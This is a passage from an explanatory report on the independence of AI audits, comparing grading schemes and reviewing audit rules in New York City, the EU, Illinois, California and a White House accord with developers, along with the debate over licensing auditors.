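Under CDT's scheme the audit has medium independence, because a reasonably disinterested outsider did it by agreement and controlled both the questions and the report. Its access, length and scope fit AAL-2. On the three axes it scores 2, 0 and 1, for an overall grade of 0. Changing one or two details shows what each scheme measures:

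| Version of the audit | CDT | AAL | Three axes | Lowest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | Medium | AAL-2 | 2, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Improved: another supplier's AI and tools, and tamper-evident logs | Medium | AAL-2 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Improved, but the developer can block the report | Low | AAL-2 for those who see it | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
| Improved, but with three weeks of API access to one system | Medium | AAL-1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2 |
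| Improved, but done by a team in the developer's own reporting line | Low | None | 1, 2, 2 | 1 |

CDT's levels depend on the relationship between the firm and the developer, so changing the software or logs does not change the level. The assurance levels depend mostly on how much the firm examined. At AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so they can rely on logs that the developer could have edited. AAL-3 and AAL-4 would address that risk but would cost much more.

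The three-axis scheme shows the two weaknesses in the original audit but misses others. Its grade for control depends on who hires and pays the auditor, so the firm still gets a 2 even if the developer can suppress everything it writes. The grades also stay the same if the auditor gets three weeks of queries instead of four months of deep access. An employer or insurer who relied on the scheme alone could trust an audit that was brief and censored but had excellent records.

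Tamper-evident logging is mostly an engineering task, although it cannot repair records made before the developer installed it. Using another supplier's AI is harder, because few developers would let a competitor's model read their internal logs. The firm could instead run an open-weight model on a sealed computer in the developer's offices. That model might be less capable than the developer's own and miss more faults overall, but it could still catch more of the faults the developer had missed. With the formula's 10% miss rate for the developer, an auditor that misses 20% of faults, and whose misses are uncorrelated with the developer's, catches 80% of the faults the developer missed. An auditor that misses 10% with a correlation of 0.89 catches only 10% of them.

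The firm could also have its staff reread a random sample of the logs. If they reread 1,000 and found nothing that the AI agent had overlooked, the upper limit on the share of logs with an overlooked problem would be about 0.3%, or 6,000 of the two million, as with 1,000 clean answers from a chatbot. A reader who trusts the developer not to edit its logs can give less weight to the low grade for evidence, but not to the 0 for shared components, because two copies of a model can miss the same fault even if everyone is honest.

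## What laws and public commitments require of auditors

Most rules on AI audits are meant to keep auditors independent by listing ties they may not have. These rules usually let the company choose and pay its auditor, and some don't cover access or publication. New York City's rule, the oldest, has achieved little because companies decide for themselves whether it applies to them.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

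New York City passed Local Law 144 in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law forbids employers to screen candidates with an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

The city's rules describe an independent auditor as someone capable of objective and impartial judgement. They exclude anyone who has helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and anyone who, during the audit, works for the employer or the vendor or has a financial interest in either. The law gives auditors no right to see data, and the employer or vendor can still choose and pay the auditor. The auditor can also take a job with the vendor soon after the audit ends.

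New York City specifies the test that auditors must run under Local Law 144. For each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two, the auditor divides the group's pass rate by that of the most successful group. The test does not cover age or disability. It would expose software that passes Black women at two-thirds of the rate for Black men, which the pymetrics audit could not detect. But the city set no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.67 and go on using the software. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025), whose survey introduced the three levels of independence, noted that testing against a defined standard can trigger compulsory fixes or keep a product off the market. Local Law 144 attaches neither consequence to its test.

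An employer may rely on an audit that pools several employers' data if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers each screen 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same ranking software. Nine pass half of each sex, while the tenth passes half the men and only 30% of the women. The tenth employer's own ratio of women's to men's pass rates is 0.60, but it can publish the pooled ratio of 0.96 (48% divided by 50%).

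Few employers have published audits under New York City's Local Law 144. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. An employer whose managers make the final decision can conclude that its software falls outside this definition, and it doesn't have to report that conclusion to anyone. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer that published nothing ignored the law or had no duty to publish.

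The city did little to find out. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller's office reported that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about these tools in roughly two years. Three-quarters of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached that department. Relying on complaints was unlikely to work well anyway, because a candidate who gets no notice has no reason to suspect that software made the decision. The department had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

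The fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of illegal use counts as a separate violation, so a year of it could in theory cost about $550,000. Fines that large might have changed employers' behaviour if they had expected anyone to check.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. It requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit of their compliance at least once a year. A firm cannot do the audit if, in the previous 12 months, it sold the company other services related to the matters being audited, and it must promise not to sell such services for 12 months afterwards. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. The firm must have proven expertise in risk management.

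These limits leave some room for conflicts. The ten-year limit is much longer than the three years Gujarat allowed its pollution auditors. The explicit ban on other services covers only those related to the audit. A firm that earns far more from the platform's tax work than from the audit might therefore still qualify, unless someone shows that this breaches the Act's general rule against conflicts of interest.

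The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If it isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt the auditor's recommendations or explain why it won't. The platform must publish the audit report and its own response within three months of receiving the report. It can remove confidential information from the public version, but the European Commission and the national regulator get the full text. Breaches of the Act can lead to fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

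The first reports came out in late 2024, most of them from the largest accountancy firms. Several platforms received a negative opinion from an auditor they had chosen and paid, which is some evidence that the rules worked. That evidence is weakened because a negative conclusion on a single obligation makes the overall opinion negative. A reader who sees only the overall opinion cannot tell whether the platform failed one obligation or many.

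Auditors struggled most with the Act's vaguer duties. A platform has to take "reasonable" measures against risks to elections or children, but the Act does not define how much risk may remain. Some auditors used definitions and benchmarks that the platform itself supplied, so the platform influenced the standard it was judged by, even though it could not change the verdict. Auditors gave no conclusion on some matters that the Commission was already investigating.

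ChatGPT's search function now falls under the Act, so OpenAI will have to commission an audit of this kind, probably by the end of 2027. The audit will cover OpenAI's duties as a search engine operator, but not its unreleased models or the agents it uses internally.

### Outside evaluators under the EU's code of practice

The EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI covers more of what happens before release. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show how they meet the AI Act's requirements. Those who sign its safety chapter promise to have independent outside evaluators test their most powerful models, in addition to running their own tests. The evaluators should not depend on the developer for money, operations or management, and the developer should not control their conclusions.

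There are two exceptions. A developer can skip outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model that has already been through the process. This saves effort on minor updates, but the developer makes the comparison itself and doesn't have to hire outside evaluators who might disagree. A developer can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

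Under the second exception, a shortage of evaluators can be a reason for having no evaluation. The think tank interface wants the EU's AI Office and member states to fund more assessors through grants and competitions, and to consider building up government testing bodies. A larger supply would make the exception harder to use. Agreeing on who counts as qualified would also help. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on evaluators' qualifications and independence.

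Under the code, developers report the evaluation results to the AI Office, but the public may get only a summary. A developer pays no fine for breaking the code itself, but it may have to prove another way that it complies with the Act. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model without the developer's agreement, even where the code's exceptions apply.

### Illinois makes audits of developers compulsory

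Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins a year later.

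The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires some AI companies to hire a third-party auditor every year. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in the safety of these models. The company and the auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the results.

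The Act does not define "financial interest". Shares would presumably count, but it is less clear whether a large consulting contract or free use of the developer's models for other research would. The Act does not limit how many years an auditor can serve or require a cooling-off period for staff who move between the auditor and the developer.

Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The wording is broad, but it does not expressly mention testing a model or interviewing staff. To protect secrets, the developer can make auditors work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who leaves without notes will find it hard to defend a disputed finding, and nobody else will be able to recheck the evidence.

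The auditor reports only whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which includes following the safety framework that the developer itself wrote. If the framework requires a test for help with cyberattacks before every release, an auditor who learns that staff skipped the test must report it if the deviation is material. But if the framework allows the release of a model that gives attackers a great deal of help, a developer that releases one may still have complied fully. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the audit covers that rule. A determined auditor could therefore check whether the developer's public claims about safety are true, which would be more useful than checking procedures.

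The report must describe the audit's methods, the information reviewed, any material deviations and any conflicts of interest among the people involved. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer may redact the report only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

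Illinois officials are entitled only to the redacted version, even on request, whereas the European Commission receives platforms' audit reports in full. A state lawyer who suspects that a developer has labelled a damaging finding as a trade secret may therefore have no easy way to check. The Act also sets no deadline for auditors to finish.

A developer that fails to have an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that, and only the attorney general can sue. For the smallest company the Act covers, $1 million is 0.2% of yearly revenue. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6%, which would be $30 million for the same company. A demanding audit might cost $1 million or more, so the first penalty may be no larger than the saving from skipping one. Bad publicity would probably deter a leading developer more than the fine would.

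### California regulates the auditors

On 9 September 2026, California enacted two laws that regulate auditors but do not require any company to have an audit.

The first, AB 1405, requires the state's Government Operations Agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, without registering. A journalist's test of a public chatbot would almost certainly not count.

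The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from any relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship. Auditors cannot review their own work. People who worked for the auditee in the past 12 months cannot join the audit if they had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. People conducting an audit cannot negotiate for a job with the auditee during the audit.

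An earlier draft would have banned auditors from accepting such a job for 12 months after the audit. Under the final law, an auditor can apply for one right after signing the report, so the hope of being hired can still influence what the auditor writes.

Auditors give their reports to the auditee, and the law does not require anyone to publish them. Each report must list the limits of the audit, including material gaps in the evidence or access. This is useful because it records what the company held back, which auditors have no legal right to see. Auditors must also keep their documentation for ten years and may not punish employees who report misconduct. The agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it a chance to correct the problem.

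The law treats licensed accountants as meeting its rules on independence and reporting if they follow their own profession's standards, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. Those standards are more developed than any in AI auditing, but they were not written with AI developers in mind, and a board of accountants may find it hard to judge whether someone tested a model competently.

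The second law, SB 813, covers a more select group called independent verification organisations. The same agency must publish criteria for recognising them by 1 January 2028. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), they may accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, but not fees tied to results. They must be independent of those companies in their operations and management. Once recognised, they must report every year on their methods and on any funding changes that affect their independence.

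Lawmakers dropped two important provisions from earlier drafts of the bill (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). One would have ruled out *financial* dependence too. An assessor that earned most of its income from one developer would have failed that test, but now it may pass if the agency thinks the money does not affect the assessor's judgement. Under the other provision, if a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case.

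Virginia has gone less far. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study licensing independent AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified for the two in California.

More requirements may follow. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". For now, Illinois is the only state with a law that makes leading developers hire an auditor.

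### The White House accord

The six companies in the White House agreement, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, have promised to do so sooner. The White House published their deadlines in early December. By 31 December, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance, Stan reports.

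The companies will hire auditors a month before the standards that those auditors might check are due. An auditor hired early could help draft the standards, but would then be reviewing its own work.

The published deadlines do not include the names of any auditors. The accord accepts outside evaluators as well as auditors, so some companies may be able to choose an organization they already work with. Anthropic, for example, could perhaps name METR, which already works in its offices.

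Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not specify who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. She adds that two developers could both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. One could give a non-profit six months and a right to publish, while the other could pay its usual consultancy for a two-week review and release a single paragraph.

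Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, as *Fortune* disclosed beside her article. Her remedies include minimum qualifications and, where appropriate, accreditation, which would bring business to firms like hers and make it harder for new ones to compete. This commercial interest is a reason to be careful about her remedies, but it doesn't weaken her description of the gap, since anyone can check whether the accord defines independence.

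Evaluators have proposed their own definitions. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter says that AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them from inside, do other significant business with those organisations, or pay them according to their findings. It also says that each company should admit several such organisations and let them explain where they disagree. If the six companies adopted these terms, a consultancy with large contracts elsewhere in one of them could not be that company's evaluator.

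The forum's more detailed standard, AEF-1, also has gaps. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, that it is lenient about family and friends, and that it lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. In his hypothetical example, a founder gives his shares in an AI company to his sister, starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity, and receives a lucrative job offer from his sister while evaluating the company. California's law is stricter than the standard the evaluators wrote for themselves, at least on recent jobs and job offers. Bak-Coleman also says that the standard cannot address an evaluator's fear of not being invited back, and none of these laws addresses it either.

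### How much independence the rules secure

| Rule | Ties it rules out | What the public sees | Penalty | Level of independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Work on the tool; jobs or financial interests during the audit | Summary of pass rates | Up to $1,500 per violation | Medium |
| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Related services for 12 months before and after; over ten years' service; fees tied to results | Redacted report and the platform's response | Up to 6% of turnover | Medium |
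| EU code of practice | Dependence on the developer | A summary at most | None for breaking the code itself | Medium, or low if an exception applies |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Financial interests; fees tied to results | Summary and redacted report | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Medium |
| California, AB 1405 | Impairing interests; self-review; some recent jobs; job talks during the audit | Nothing required | Removal from the register | Medium at most |
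| White House accord | None stated | Nothing stated | None | Undefined |

None of these rules guarantees high independence, because in each case the company can choose its auditor. EU law comes closest to it when it lets the Commission evaluate models itself and gives researchers access to platform data under Article 40. The rules also differ more than the column of "medium" grades suggests. A platform's auditor in the EU can publish a negative opinion that could lead to a large fine, while a registered auditor in California may write an equally critical report that only the audited company reads.

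Independence alone would not make these audits useful. In September 2026 CDT published eight factors that effective outside assessment will need, and warned that a poorly built assessment system could overlook the most consequential sources of risk or the harms that most affect people. The Illinois Act, for example, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage, so software that unfairly rejects 100,000 job applicants would not count.

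The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are notoriously hard to build, and that there is little agreement on which risks matter most. Even if a law forbids auditors from owning shares in a developer, they may still lack a good test to use.

### The dispute over licensing auditors

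Almost anyone can currently call themselves an AI auditor. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (July 2025) described AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discussed the case for turning it into a profession. A licence could give buyers some evidence of an auditor's competence, and the state would be able to revoke it if the auditor lied.

*Registration* puts an auditor's name and methods on a public list. *Accreditation* means a recognised body has checked the auditor's competence and impartiality. A *licence* is legal permission to work. California's register has some of the force of a licence because it comes with conduct rules and a ban on unregistered work. But the law requires no examination before an auditor registers, and the state must publish a statement that registration is not an endorsement.

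The main international standard for accrediting AI auditors is ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025. It sets requirements for bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. It builds on older rules that forbid certification bodies to sell management-system consultancy to the clients they certify, which addresses the risk that they review their own work. But a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 shows that a company has a suitable system for managing AI risks, not that any particular model is safe. An accredited body could correctly certify the vendor of the ranking software without measuring how often the software rejects older applicants.

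The head of the Transparency Coalition argued at a hearing on AB 1405 that registered auditors could give the public the kind of confidence that audited accounts give investors, according to Citizen Portal. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill as drafted. It called the register "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors, and said this would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust. The chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but its point about standards is fair. An employer can check a register to see who is allowed to audit the ranking software, but may wrongly assume that everyone listed is good at the job.

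Licensing could also worsen the shortage of evaluators, and its cost would weigh more heavily on small ones. If getting and keeping a licence cost $100,000 a year, a firm with ten audits a year could add $10,000 to the price of each, while a university group with only one would have to raise the full $100,000. The rules would then favour large firms, which are also the most likely to sell other services to AI companies.

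The people who write the standards can shape them to serve their own interests. California's working groups must include both engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts. The engineers know what auditors could feasibly check, but their employers would benefit from an easy examination. Established auditors would benefit from a difficult one that keeps rivals out.

The UK government's roadmap takes a slower route. It favours having a group of interested organisations first draft a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need. Professional certification might come later. This avoids writing a poor standard into law, but for some years nobody will be able to stop a bad auditor from working.

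The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes combining accreditation with funding. It says that claims about AI safety rely entirely on tests by companies or by vendors that companies select. This overlooks tests by journalists and academics, but it describes the audits under most of these laws well. A body that accredited evaluators and also paid them could reduce their dependence on developers, which accreditation alone would not do.

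Evidence from other kinds of auditing suggests that a licence alone has limited value. The threat of losing their permission to work did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest, and Arthur Andersen was a licensed accountancy firm when it approved Enron's accounts. A licence would be more useful if auditors' work were also regularly rechecked, as in the Gujarat experiment.

The first compulsory audits of leading developers will probably begin before such a system exists. Illinois requires developers to start hiring auditors on 1 January 2028. California has until the same date to publish its criteria for verification organisations, and its register may not open until a year later. The Illinois auditors are supposed to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Unless someone writes suitable standards for AI in 2027, they will have to borrow from accountancy or decide for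 themselves what qualifies.
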